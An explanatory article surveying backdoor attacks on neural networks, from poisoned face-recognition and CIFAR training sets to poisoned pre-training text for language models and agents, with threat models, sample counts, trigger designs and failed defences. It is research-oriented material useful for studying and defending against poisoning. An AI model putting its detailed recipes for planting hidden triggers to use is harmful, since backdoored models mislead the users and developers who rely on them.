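# Backdoor attacks on neural networks through poisoned training data, training runs and pre-trained models

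## What a backdoor is and where an attacker can plant one

A backdoor attack gives an attacker hidden control over a neural network. The network works normally unless its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, which makes it do what the attacker wants. Researchers have studied these attacks intensively since 2017, first on image classifiers and later on language models and the software agents built on them.

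A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets these weights. In the simplest case, a developer collects examples with the right answers, such as photographs of faces labelled with names, and an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the network's answers are close to the given ones across the whole collection. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a face. The network can learn any regularity in the examples that helps it match the given answers, including one that someone put there on purpose.

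Developers usually train large models in two steps. Pre-training fits a model to a large, broad data set, which for language models is mostly text from the web. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller data set for a particular job, such as filtering spam. Often one organisation does the pre-training and another does the fine-tuning, because pre-training is expensive. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg noted in *BadNets* (2017) that training an image network from scratch often took weeks on many processors, while adapting an existing one could take a few hours on a single processor.

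### The definition and the two measures

Suppose an office replaces its staff badges with a face recognition system at the door. Someone has tampered with the system's training, and it now identifies anybody who wears a particular pair of reading glasses as a senior manager with access to every room. It works normally for everyone else, including people who wear other glasses. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduces the attack with a case much like this one. The hidden behaviour is the backdoor, the glasses are the trigger ("key" in the paper), and the manager's name is the target label. A model that writes text or issues commands has no labels to choose from, so the attacker aims for a target behaviour instead.

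Their formal definition consists of a target label, a key, and a function that maps the key to the set of all inputs that should set off the backdoor. For the glasses, that set contains every photograph, from any angle, of any face wearing them. The attack works if the model is very likely to assign the target label to a randomly chosen member of the set. Because the definition uses a set of inputs, the trigger can be a word or a condition as well as a fixed patch of pixels. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), for example, describes a language model backdoor triggered by the emotional style of a text.

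The name comes from ordinary software, where a backdoor is code that lets in anyone who types a secret password. Both kinds of backdoor are secret and leave the system behaving normally when nobody is using them. A backdoor in a neural network is harder to find because it consists of weights that look like all the other weights, whereas a programmer can read source code.

Every experiment in this field reports two numbers. In the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, slightly simplified, where f is the model, x an input, y its correct label and T(x) the same input with the trigger added, they are:

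- clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]
- attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target label ]

An attacker needs both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy to be high. A door system that identifies every face as "the manager" has an attack success rate of 100%. But its clean accuracy would be below 0.1% on a test set with equally many photographs of each of 1,283 people, the number in Chen and colleagues' data, so no office would install it. A system trained without a backdoor has excellent clean accuracy, but its attack success rate is low, so it is useless to the intruder.

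High clean accuracy also helps a backdoored model pass the user's checks. In Gu and colleagues' account, the user tests the delivered model on held-back validation examples and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. A backdoored model passes because none of those photographs shows the glasses. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, conclude that test accuracy alone cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. A larger test set does not help unless it happens to contain the trigger.

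Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable. If an experimenter adds the trigger to test images of all classes, images that already belong to the target class count as successes, so a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on ten equally common classes. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, avoid this by counting only inputs from the other classes, and call the result the label flip rate. Their clean model for judging film reviews still had a label flip rate of 4.2% because of ordinary errors. Chen and colleagues added a check with a wrong key, a different pair of glasses that should never make the model identify the wearer as the manager. If it does, the model has merely learned to associate glasses in general with the manager.

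In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study backdoors in language-model agents, programs in which a model carries out commands on a computer. They give the agent each triggered prompt 32 times, and their main results count a success if any attempt produces the target behaviour. They reason that an agent in use encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and that the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is a fair way to describe the danger, but it gives a much higher success rate than a single attempt would.

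### Two attacks that resemble backdoors

An adversarial example also makes a model give a wrong answer on an input the attacker chooses, but the attacker changes only the input, typically by computing a small alteration to an image that pushes this particular model towards an error. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the model first and can then use almost any convenient trigger.

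Glasses have been used in both kinds of attack. Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with glasses before Chen and colleagues did, but theirs was an adversarial attack and needed a specially crafted pair for each wearer. Chen and colleagues' backdoor works with a pair from a shop, and anyone who knows the trigger can wear them. The universal adversarial patch is harder to tell apart from a backdoor, because a single crafted pattern misleads an untampered model on many different inputs. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor. They distinguish the two because the patch's appearance depends on the model's properties, while the attacker chooses a trigger freely, and they add that triggers usually succeed far more often.

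A backdoor attack requires two steps. Somebody must plant the association, and somebody must later present the trigger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. However, the attacker can sometimes leave the second step to the victim. Hu and colleagues tested triggers made of ordinary text, such as a company's name in a file path, that appear in the victim's own requests. With such a trigger, the attacker doesn't need to alter any inputs after planting the backdoor.

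The other related attack is poisoning that only lowers accuracy. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples, and it is much older than the backdoor literature. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to attacks on computer-worm detection in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. In the spam case, attackers sent junk mail full of words from legitimate messages, so that a filter trained on it began to block real mail. They aimed to make the filter useless, so the damage showed in the ordinary performance figures, which a backdoor leaves unchanged.

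Poisoning is one method of planting a backdoor, but each can occur without the other. Poisoning can also change a model's answer on a few chosen inputs without a trigger, which Vassilev and colleagues class separately as targeted poisoning. An attacker who can write to the weights directly can plant a backdoor without poisoning any training data.

### Four points of access

Whether a backdoor attack works depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attack is usually called white-box if the attacker knows the model's weights, gray-box if they know only its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), and black-box if they know neither. What the attacker can change depends mainly on the stage of the model's life at which they intervene. Gao and colleagues distinguish six such stages. This section groups them into four by counting outsourced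 training, tampered code and joint training by several parties as part of the training run.

| Point of access | Who could hold it | What they can change | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Authors of web pages that a developer copies; data vendors; paid or volunteer contributors; an insider on the collection team | A small share of the training examples, sometimes with their labels | The rest of the data, the model's architecture and weights, any later training |
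| Training run | A cloud company that trains to order; an engineer with access; the author of a code library; a participant in joint training | For a hired trainer, the data, the settings and the weights; for the others, only the code or their own contribution | The user's private validation data; a library's author also sees neither the training data nor the model |
| Pre-trained model supply | The original publisher; anyone who republishes an altered copy | Every weight in the released model, and the files packaged with it | The settings of the user's fine-tuning, and often its data |
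| Deployed model | Malicious software on the user's device; another program on the same server | Some of the stored weights, on disk or in memory | The training data; in some attacks also the existing values of the weights |

The first three belong to the production stage, everything that happens before a model goes into use. The last is the deployment stage.

An attacker has the least control at data collection. Chen and colleagues considered an insider who slips a few to a few tens of photographs into the training set of a badge system, without knowing the model or seeing the other photographs. The supplier in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* contributes a small part of a fine-tuning data set and does not control the architecture, the training settings or the inputs that the finished model will receive. Hu and colleagues assume a still weaker attacker, who can add text to the pre-training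 data, up to 0.1% of the total, and knows nothing about how the developer will turn the resulting model into an agent. Some data attackers cannot set the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anybody can submit a file to a shared security platform but antivirus tools label it as malicious or benign.

The training data for a language model consists of several collections with different owners. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reviews attacks through the example answers that developers use for fine-tuning and through preference data, which records human judgements of which of two answers is better. A stranger can publish a web page that might be collected for training, but would presumably need a contract or an accomplice to tamper with a laboratory's preference data.

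Attackers who target the training run differ widely in how much they can see and control. In the attack Gu and colleagues describe, a hired trainer may add samples, change the learning settings or set the weights by hand, as long as the model keeps the architecture the user ordered and passes the accuracy check. Someone who writes a widely used code library does not see the samples, settings or weights, but Gao and colleagues point out that tampered code could reach the largest number of victims. In joint training, many participants compute updates on their own data and a central server combines them. The data is private, so the server cannot inspect it, and this shields an attacker.

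An attacker who supplies a pre-trained model controls all of its weights but not the user's fine-tuning, which changes the weights again and may remove the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker does not know the fine-tuning settings. They test one case where the attacker has the user's data set, because it is public, and another where the attacker has only data from a similar task. A supplier can also plant a backdoor outside the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes one in the chat template, the formatting instructions packaged with a language model, which alters the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

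An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a deployed model, after the buyer has tested it. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) assume an attacker who can overwrite a limited number of weights on the victim's machine and who knows the model's architecture but not necessarily its existing weight values. Other attacks don't need write access to the model file, because they use hardware faults to flip individual bits in memory. Qi and colleagues argue that controlling a model's production may be impractical in many industrial settings and that ordinary users' devices are easier to attack, but this depends on who has each kind of access.

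*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) ranks attacker positions like those in the table from weakest to strongest: third-party data, third-party training and third-party models. At each step the attacker has more control and the defender has less, and an attack designed for a weaker position also works from a stronger one. This holds if the user runs the supplied model unchanged. If the user fine-tunes it, someone who poisons the fine-tuning data can alter the model after it has left the supplier's control. The ranking also doesn't account for how common each position is. Many more people can post text on the web than can run a cloud training service, so a weak attack from a low-ranked position may matter more than a strong one from a higher position.

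### From image classifiers to language models

Gao and colleagues mention a neural network backdoor from 2013, but the field began to grow quickly in 2017. That year, *BadNets* examined outsourced training and downloaded models. Its best-known demonstration was a traffic sign classifier that mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Also in 2017, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could achieve a similar effect with a handful of poisoned samples and no control over the training itself. Their attacker needs much less access than the one in *BadNets*, a difference that later accounts sometimes miss. Gao and colleagues introduce both papers as cases where the attacker has access to the training data and the model, although Chen and colleagues' threat model expressly rules that out.

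In 2020 Kurita and colleagues applied the idea to pre-trained language models, using rare words as triggers and backdoors designed to survive the user's fine-tuning. By then people commonly downloaded such models and adapted them, so one backdoored release could in principle reach many separate systems. Agents have since increased the potential harm, because the target behaviour in Hu and colleagues' work is a command that runs on the user's computer, whereas earlier attacks produced a wrong label.

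Experiments can show how much access an attacker needs, because the researcher grants the attacker a certain position and measures what follows. They provide little evidence about who has that access. An experiment may show that an attack succeeds with fifty poisoned photographs, but researchers have to measure supply channels and examine past incidents to learn whether anyone outside the laboratory could get those photographs into a real training set.

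## Experiments on poisoning part of an image training set

Chen and colleagues' 2017 experiments assumed an insider who could only add a few labelled photographs to the training set, without knowing the model or seeing the rest of the data. Much of the earlier research on poisoning had assumed an attacker who knew the model or the data, or who could supply a large part of the training set, such as 20%. Chen and colleagues aimed for between 5 and about 50 poisoned samples, although some of their tests used up to 1,154.

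Every poisoned sample in these experiments shows the trigger, usually with another person's face, and is falsely labeled with the target person's name.

### The data and the model

The experiments used the YouTube Aligned Face data set, which consists of video frames adjusted so that the faces line up. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They split these into a training set, a set from which the attacker made poisoned samples, and a test set with 10 images of each person. The attacker therefore used no training photographs, but the attacker's images came from the same collection and were aligned the same way, so they probably resembled the training data more closely than an outsider's pictures would.

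They mainly attacked DeepID, a nine-layer face recognition network that they trained from scratch. When trained without poisoned data, it had an accuracy of 97.83% on clean images. They counted an attack as a success only if the model gave the target label a probability above 0.85, because a security system would normally reject an uncertain match. This is stricter than counting every image for which the target label is the most probable.

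### One photograph as the trigger

The simplest trigger is a single photograph, for example one of the attacker's own face. The attacker makes several copies, adds a little random noise to each, labels them with the target's name and puts them into the training set. The noise stands for the small differences that cameras introduce. In the notation of the formal definition, if k is the photograph, the set of inputs that should set off the backdoor is:

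- Σ(k) = { clip(k + δ) }, where every entry of δ lies between −5 and 5

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and "clip" keeps the result within that range.

Chen and colleagues found that five noisy copies of a photograph in the training set were enough to plant a backdoor. They ran the experiment ten times, and each time tested the trained model on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. The model identified all of them as the target with almost complete confidence. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

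This backdoor is very narrow, though. The test copies differed from the poisoned ones only by noise that a person would hardly notice. The experiment shows that a network can memorise one picture from five near-identical copies, but it didn't test a new photograph of the attacker at the door, which would differ in pose, lighting and expression.

### Patterns and glasses as triggers

A pattern works as a trigger on many different faces, so the network has to learn something more general. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of adding a pattern to a photograph.

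The first is blending. The attacker mixes the whole photograph x with a pattern k of the same size:

- x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

The blend ratio α lies between 0 and 1. At 0.2, every pixel is one fifth pattern and four fifths photograph. The patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random coloured noise.

The second method pastes an accessory, such as a pair of glasses, onto the face and leaves the other pixels unchanged, because nobody can wear a pattern that covers the whole picture. The third, the blended accessory, applies the blending formula only to the pixels that the glasses cover. At α = 1, it is the same as the second method.

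The attacker can choose one blend ratio for the poisoned samples and another for the attack. The pattern should be faint in the training images because somebody may look through them. Once the system is running, the attacker controls what the camera sees and can show the pattern at full strength. This works because the network responds more strongly as the pattern gets stronger, even beyond the strength it saw in training. With 115 poisoned samples containing the random pattern at a blend ratio of 0.2, the attack success rate was 1.83% for test images with the pattern at 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5. The poisoned models always returned the target label when Chen and colleagues gave them the pattern without a face.

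At a strength of 0.2, a person can easily see the cartoon as a watermark, while the random pattern is still hard to notice. The attacker would therefore have to make the cartoon fainter, and the attack worked even with the cartoon at 0.02 in the training images. When the test images contained the cartoon at 0.2, 115 poisoned samples gave a success rate of 83.00%, and 577 gave 99.89%. With 1,154 samples, however, clean accuracy fell to 95.59%, probably because a photograph with so faint a cartoon is almost the same as an ordinary photograph with the wrong label, and training on a thousand of them teaches the model to misidentify ordinary photographs.

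Pasted glasses needed fewer poisoned samples than any other wearable trigger. 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate of about 90% with medium-sized glasses, whether purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%, and a different pair of glasses never set off the backdoor.

The success of the blended accessory attack varied much more between pairs of glasses. Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the poisoned samples at a ratio of 0.2 but showed them at full strength in the test images. Medium purple sunglasses still exceeded 90% success with 57 samples. Large black-framed glasses reached only 7.25% with the same number, and medium black-framed glasses reached 22.13% with 115. Black frames needed about ten times as many samples as the sunglasses, and every pair exceeded 90% only at 577. Chen and colleagues suggest that the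 sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

According to the paper's abstract, around 50 samples are enough for a success rate above 90%. This is correct for the better triggers, but an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model can't be sure which triggers those are. They could test triggers on a model of their own, though this would take time and data.

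### Real glasses on real people

Digitally pasted glasses always sit straight, so Chen and colleagues also tested real ones. They photographed five friends from five angles, in a pair of sunglasses and in a pair of reading glasses. They tested one person at a time, poisoning the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses and up to 180 digitally edited faces. The model therefore never saw the test person's face in training. The blended accessory attack needed both photographs and edited faces, so an attacker would have to photograph helpers or collect such pictures elsewhere.

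The results varied greatly from person to person. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached a success rate of 100% after only 40 poisoned samples, but the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The attack was harder with the reading glasses. After 80 samples, everyone reached at least 20%, or one of the five photographs taken of each person with each pair. Chen and colleagues point out that one working angle may be enough to get through a door. An intruder can turn their head and try again if nobody is watching and the system allows repeated attempts.

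A test with five people and two pairs of glasses can't show how often physical triggers work in general. Abbasi and colleagues describe later experiments with sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and other objects. Those experiments found that physical triggers can work well under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

### How few is few?

Chen and colleagues compare their 57 poisoned samples with the whole data set of 600,000 images, of which 57 is roughly 0.01%. However, all 57 are labelled with the same name. The data set covers 1,283 people, so the average person has about 468 images. If the target is someone with that many images, the poisoned samples bring the total under their name to 525, of which about 11% are poisoned.

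The same arithmetic for the other DeepID experiments gives:

| Poisoned samples | Share of the whole set | Share of an average target's images | Examples of what they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0008% | 1% | 100% for near-copies of one photograph |
| 57 | 0.01% | 11% | About 90% for medium pasted glasses; 7.25% for large black frames, blended |
| 115 | 0.02% | 20% | 97.43% for the random pattern; 22.13% for medium black frames, blended |
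| 577 | 0.1% | 55% | Over 90% for every pair of glasses, blended |

These shares are slightly too low, because some of each person's images went into the other two parts of the data.

Because of how the model was trained, the poisoned share of the target's images is more informative than the poisoned share of the whole data set. Some people had far more images than others, so Chen and colleagues used 90 images of each person in each pass over the data. If the sampling treated the poisoned images like the target's other images, about 10 of the target's 90 were poisoned. Adding another 10,000 people to the data set would reduce the overall share from 0.01% to about 0.001%, but about 10 of the target's 90 images would still be poisoned. An attacker could raise the target's share by picking someone with few photographs. For somebody with 100 images, the minimum in this data set, 57 poisoned samples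 would make up 36% of that person's images.

A few samples suffice in the sense that the attacker has little work to do, since preparing 57 edited photographs is easy and one insider could add them. But for the hardest glasses, the poisoned samples outnumbered an average target's real photographs, so the network was not picking up a signal hidden among ten thousand times as much clean data about the same person.

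An inspector's chance of finding a poisoned sample depends on whether they draw images from the whole set or only from those labelled as the target. If they check 1,000 random images from the whole set, they have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one of the 57 poisoned samples. If they check 20 random images under the target's name, the chance is about 90%, and the poisoned image would show the wrong person. The inspector doesn't know who the target is, so they would have to check 20 images for each of the 1,283 people, or 25,660 in total. That is tedious but possible for a company's badge system. It would be much harder for a data set with millions of categories, or with none.

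### Three defences that failed

Chen and colleagues tried three simple defences. One was to look for names with unusually many images, but this didn't help because the number of images per name already varied widely in the clean data.

They also tried filtering out unusual images. They averaged all the training images, measured how far each image was from that average, and removed the farthest 5%. This removed none of the poisoned samples in either the single-photograph attack or the blended accessory attack. It is a weak test of outlier detection in general, because a face with faint glasses is still a fairly typical face, and the method ignores the labels, which are the only obviously wrong part of these samples. Researchers have since developed better filters.

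The third defence was to start from a clean pre-trained model. VGG-Face is a 38-layer network whose publishers trained it on 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept its first 37 layers fixed and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned data. The attacker could therefore influence only how the model used its existing features and could not add new ones. Clean accuracy was higher than DeepID's, at 99.56% without poison. The effect on the attack depended on the trigger:

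| Trigger | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, clean except for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon (0.05 in training, 0.2 in use) | 230 samples: 95.70% | 1,154 samples: 92.70% |
| Random pattern (0.2 in training, 0.5 in use) | 115 samples: 97.43% | 11 samples: 99.86% |
| Medium sunglasses, pasted | 57 samples: about 90% | 115 samples: 86.30%; 230 samples: 93.13% |
| Medium sunglasses, blended | 57 samples: above 90% | 577 samples: 85.44%; 1,154 samples: 95.12% |

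The pre-trained model made the cartoon and the sunglasses harder to plant, by a factor of ten or more in the blended case, but made the random pattern easier to plant. How much easier is uncertain, because 115 was the smallest number of poisoned samples in the DeepID results and fewer might also have worked. With the real reading glasses, one volunteer needed only 20 poisoned samples to reach 100% on VGG-Face, whereas 200 had not been enough on DeepID.

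A plausible explanation is that the fixed layers already respond distinctively to some patterns and barely respond to others. The last layer would then need only a few examples to connect a distinctive pattern with a name. Whatever the reason, a clean pre-trained model does not reliably protect against an attacker who can choose the trigger. Choosing well would take luck or knowledge of the pre-trained model, but such models are often public.

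### Poisoned samples with correct labels

The poisoned samples described so far are visibly mislabelled. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed how easily a defender can find such samples. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes such as birds and trucks. Then they trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole training set by how badly each label fitted its image. A person who inspected the 300 worst-fitting images would find about 20 of the poisoned ones. Removing those 20 might not remove the backdoor, since about 80 would remain and the paper found that about 75 mislabelled samples are enough to plant one. But finding them would reveal that somebody had tampered with the data.

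In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample looks correctly labelled to a person. Li and colleagues credit Turner and colleagues with the first clean-label backdoor attack. Such attacks suit attackers who can't choose the labels, such as those who submit files to a malware-scanning platform.

Turner and colleagues found that simply adding the trigger to ordinary pictures of birds and leaving the label "bird" hardly works. Even when they put the trigger on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. Training changes the weights mainly in response to errors. A network that already recognises the bird makes no error on the picture, so training does little to link the trigger to the label "bird".

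Their solution was to make the bird hard for a network to recognise while keeping it obvious to a person. They did this in two ways. One used a generative model, a network that produces images from lists of numbers, to move a picture part of the way from the target class towards another class. The other used the method behind adversarial examples. The attacker takes a separate, already trained classifier and looks for the altered image that this classifier finds hardest, without moving far from the original:

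- x_adv = the image x′ within distance ε of x for which the classifier's error on the correct label is largest

The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the correct label. The network can't easily use the bird to get the right answer, so it relies on the trigger. Measurements during training supported this explanation. The network's error on the poisoned images was low with the trigger, but without it the error stayed high through the end of training.

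The clean-label attack needed more poisoned images than the mislabelled version. About 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the data, gave a very effective backdoor. With 75 clean-label images and a fully visible trigger, the success rate exceeded 50% for only half of the classes. When Turner and colleagues also made the trigger faint, 75 images no longer worked in the class they examined, and the attack generally needed at least 300, or 0.6% of the training set and 6% of the target class. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could compensate by using a stronger trigger after training. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength trigger succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

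Developers often flip and crop images at random during training, which can also weaken an attack by moving the trigger or cutting it off. These changes made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Turner and colleagues solved the problem by placing the trigger in all four corners, after which the random changes improved the attack.

Turner and colleagues generally assumed that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and has similar data. They also tested a less-informed attacker, who prepared the images with a different type of network trained on a different data set, and found that the attack still worked but was less powerful. *HaS-Nets* (2020) separately tested the generative version, poisoning 25% of the target class. The attack reached 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on a set of clothing pictures, while a milder alteration of the images planted no backdoor with either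 data set. The paper describes the attack as weaker than ordinary ones because it is designed to be inconspicuous.

#### Hiding the trigger as well

A careful inspector might still notice the same pattern in the corners of 300 images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training data. The attack assumes that the victim downloads and fine-tunes a pre-trained model, and that the attacker has the same model.

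Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake a triggered picture of a coffee pot for a dog. They start with a picture of a dog and alter its pixels slightly, by no more than 16 on the scale of 255. They choose the changes so that inside the pre-trained model the dog produces nearly the same internal values, or features, as a coffee pot with the trigger on it. In symbols, with t the dog, s̃ the triggered coffee pot and f the model's features:

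- choose z to minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel of z more than 16 away from t

To a person, the poisoned image looks like a correctly labelled dog. When the victim trains the last layer, it learns to classify images with similar features as "dog", so the model later labels a coffee pot with the trigger "dog" too.

Saha and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean images of the target class. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture. The poisoned models correctly classified 98.2% of clean images but only 43.7% of triggered images, compared with 98.7% of triggered images for clean models. Each model chose between only two classes, so the attack succeeded on about 56% of triggered images. With 400 poisoned images, a third of the target class's training data,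 it succeeded on about 79%.

In this setting, the disguise required almost no extra samples. Saha and colleagues ran the *BadNets* attack, with false labels and visible triggers, on the same task and got nearly the same results for each number of samples. However, the disguised attack required the attacker to know the features that the victim would use. When the victim retrained three layers instead of one, the success rate fell from about 50% to 35%. The attack also became harder with more classes. On a classifier with 1,000 classes, 400 poisoned images gave a success rate of 36%, and 1,000 images gave 63%.

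In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report that the method fails entirely on networks trained from scratch, where the attacker has no fixed features to aim at. Their own attack alters the images so that training on them pushes the weights in roughly the direction the attacker wants. They present it as the first hidden-trigger attack to work on such networks. It also worked when the attacker didn't know the victim's model.

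### How few images are enough now?

The number of mislabelled samples needed has fallen further since then. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 images out of 50,000, or 0.04%. Picking the images at random gave an average attack success rate of 81% for a small patch and 87% for a blended pattern. To get more varied images, they then used a public pre-trained network to sort the candidates into 20 groups of similar pictures, and poisoned the most typical picture from each. This raised the rates to 98% and 96%, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the unpoisoned model's 94.38%. With so few samples, a random choice can waste several on nearly identical pictures. Success also depended on the target class. For the most difficult class, random selection with the patch gave about 45% and the new method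 about 89%.

These 20 images are a small share of both the whole training set and the images with the target label. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images in each class, so they make up only 0.4% of the images with the target label, far below the 11% in the face recognition example. In the same paper's results for Tiny-ImageNet, 150 poisoned samples gave a success rate of 94%. They were only 0.15% of the whole set but 23% of the images with the target label, because the data set has 200 classes with 500 images each.

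Neither percentage carries over well from one data set to another. The number of poisoned samples varies less. The more successful mislabelled attacks described here used from 5 samples (near-copies of one photograph) to about 150, although the experimenters chose these numbers and did not search for the minimum. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on a simple mathematical model and small image tests. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, a network that learns its own features needs a trigger only about three times stronger, while a network with fixed features needs one ten times stronger. The paper aimed to explain why the number of poisoned documents needed for language models stays nearly constant as the training data grows.

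Yang and colleagues' attacker has to change labels, and can read the whole published training set before choosing which images to poison. An insider like the one in Chen and colleagues' experiments would have to choose images in a way closer to random selection.

Attacks on other kinds of image model can require far more poisoned data. *TooBad* (2026) examines diffusion models, which generate images instead of classifying them. The earlier attacks in its comparison never succeeded when between 0.1% and 1% of the training data was poisoned. Its own attack, which computes an especially effective trigger, succeeded 68% of the time with 0.2% of the data poisoned and 93% of the time with 1%.

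## Experiments on poisoning the training text of language models

In the image experiments, a percentage of poisoned data was hard to interpret without knowing what it was a percentage of. This problem is bigger for language models, because even a moderately sized one trains on hundreds of billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of that text must produce hundreds of millions of tokens, while one who needs a few hundred documents could generate them with a script in an afternoon.

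### The percentage assumption

Until late 2025, research on poisoned pre-training text usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens. They planted three backdoors, each with a different effect: producing gibberish, repeating the private text in the prompt, or complying with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model's comparisons, for example between two brands of printer. After ordinary chatbot training on clean data, the gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it had a measurable effect even when they poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens.

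If attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the training text, large models look safer, because developers train them on more text. Under a common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, developers use about 20 tokens per parameter. That is 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. To supply 0.1% of the text, an attacker would have to write 12 million tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one.

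Zhang and colleagues' experiments could not show whether the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs grows in proportion to the training data. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents while increasing the amount of clean text, which separated the effect of that number from the effect of the poisoned share. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents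 at random through the text and used three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger, and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

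Gibberish has no correct label to count, so they measured perplexity, which expresses how improbable the tokens of a text are on average, according to a language model. For a text of n tokens:

- perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Random text has a much higher perplexity than fluent text. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

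With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so the attacker's contribution was tiny:

- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the largest model's training text

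The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet its backdoor was no weaker. Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, suggest that it was stronger. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model finished with an increase of about 240, while the larger ones mostly finished between 400 and 500. With 500 documents, the results hardly differed between model sizes.

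The charts also show that the trigger had little effect on the two largest models until they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which perplexity rose steeply. This is consistent with the failure of the runs with 100 poisoned documents. The minimum for these models may therefore be well below 250, but Souly and colleagues didn't test any number between 100 and 250. Their measure is an average over all the excerpts, so it doesn't show how many triggered prompts produced gibberish and can't be compared directly with an attack success rate.

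A likely reason the extra clean text made so little difference is that almost none of it contained the trigger. A larger clean corpus gives the model more examples of ordinary writing, but almost none in which ordinary writing follows the trigger, so little in it contradicts the poisoned documents.

### Scattered and concentrated poison

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, a public family of models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. They resumed pre-training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point, adding text that switched from English to German after the trigger. This behaviour let them report an attack success rate, the share of triggered texts in which the model changed language. They also tried similar-looking triggers that should have no effect, as Chen and colleagues had done with the wrong pair of glasses.

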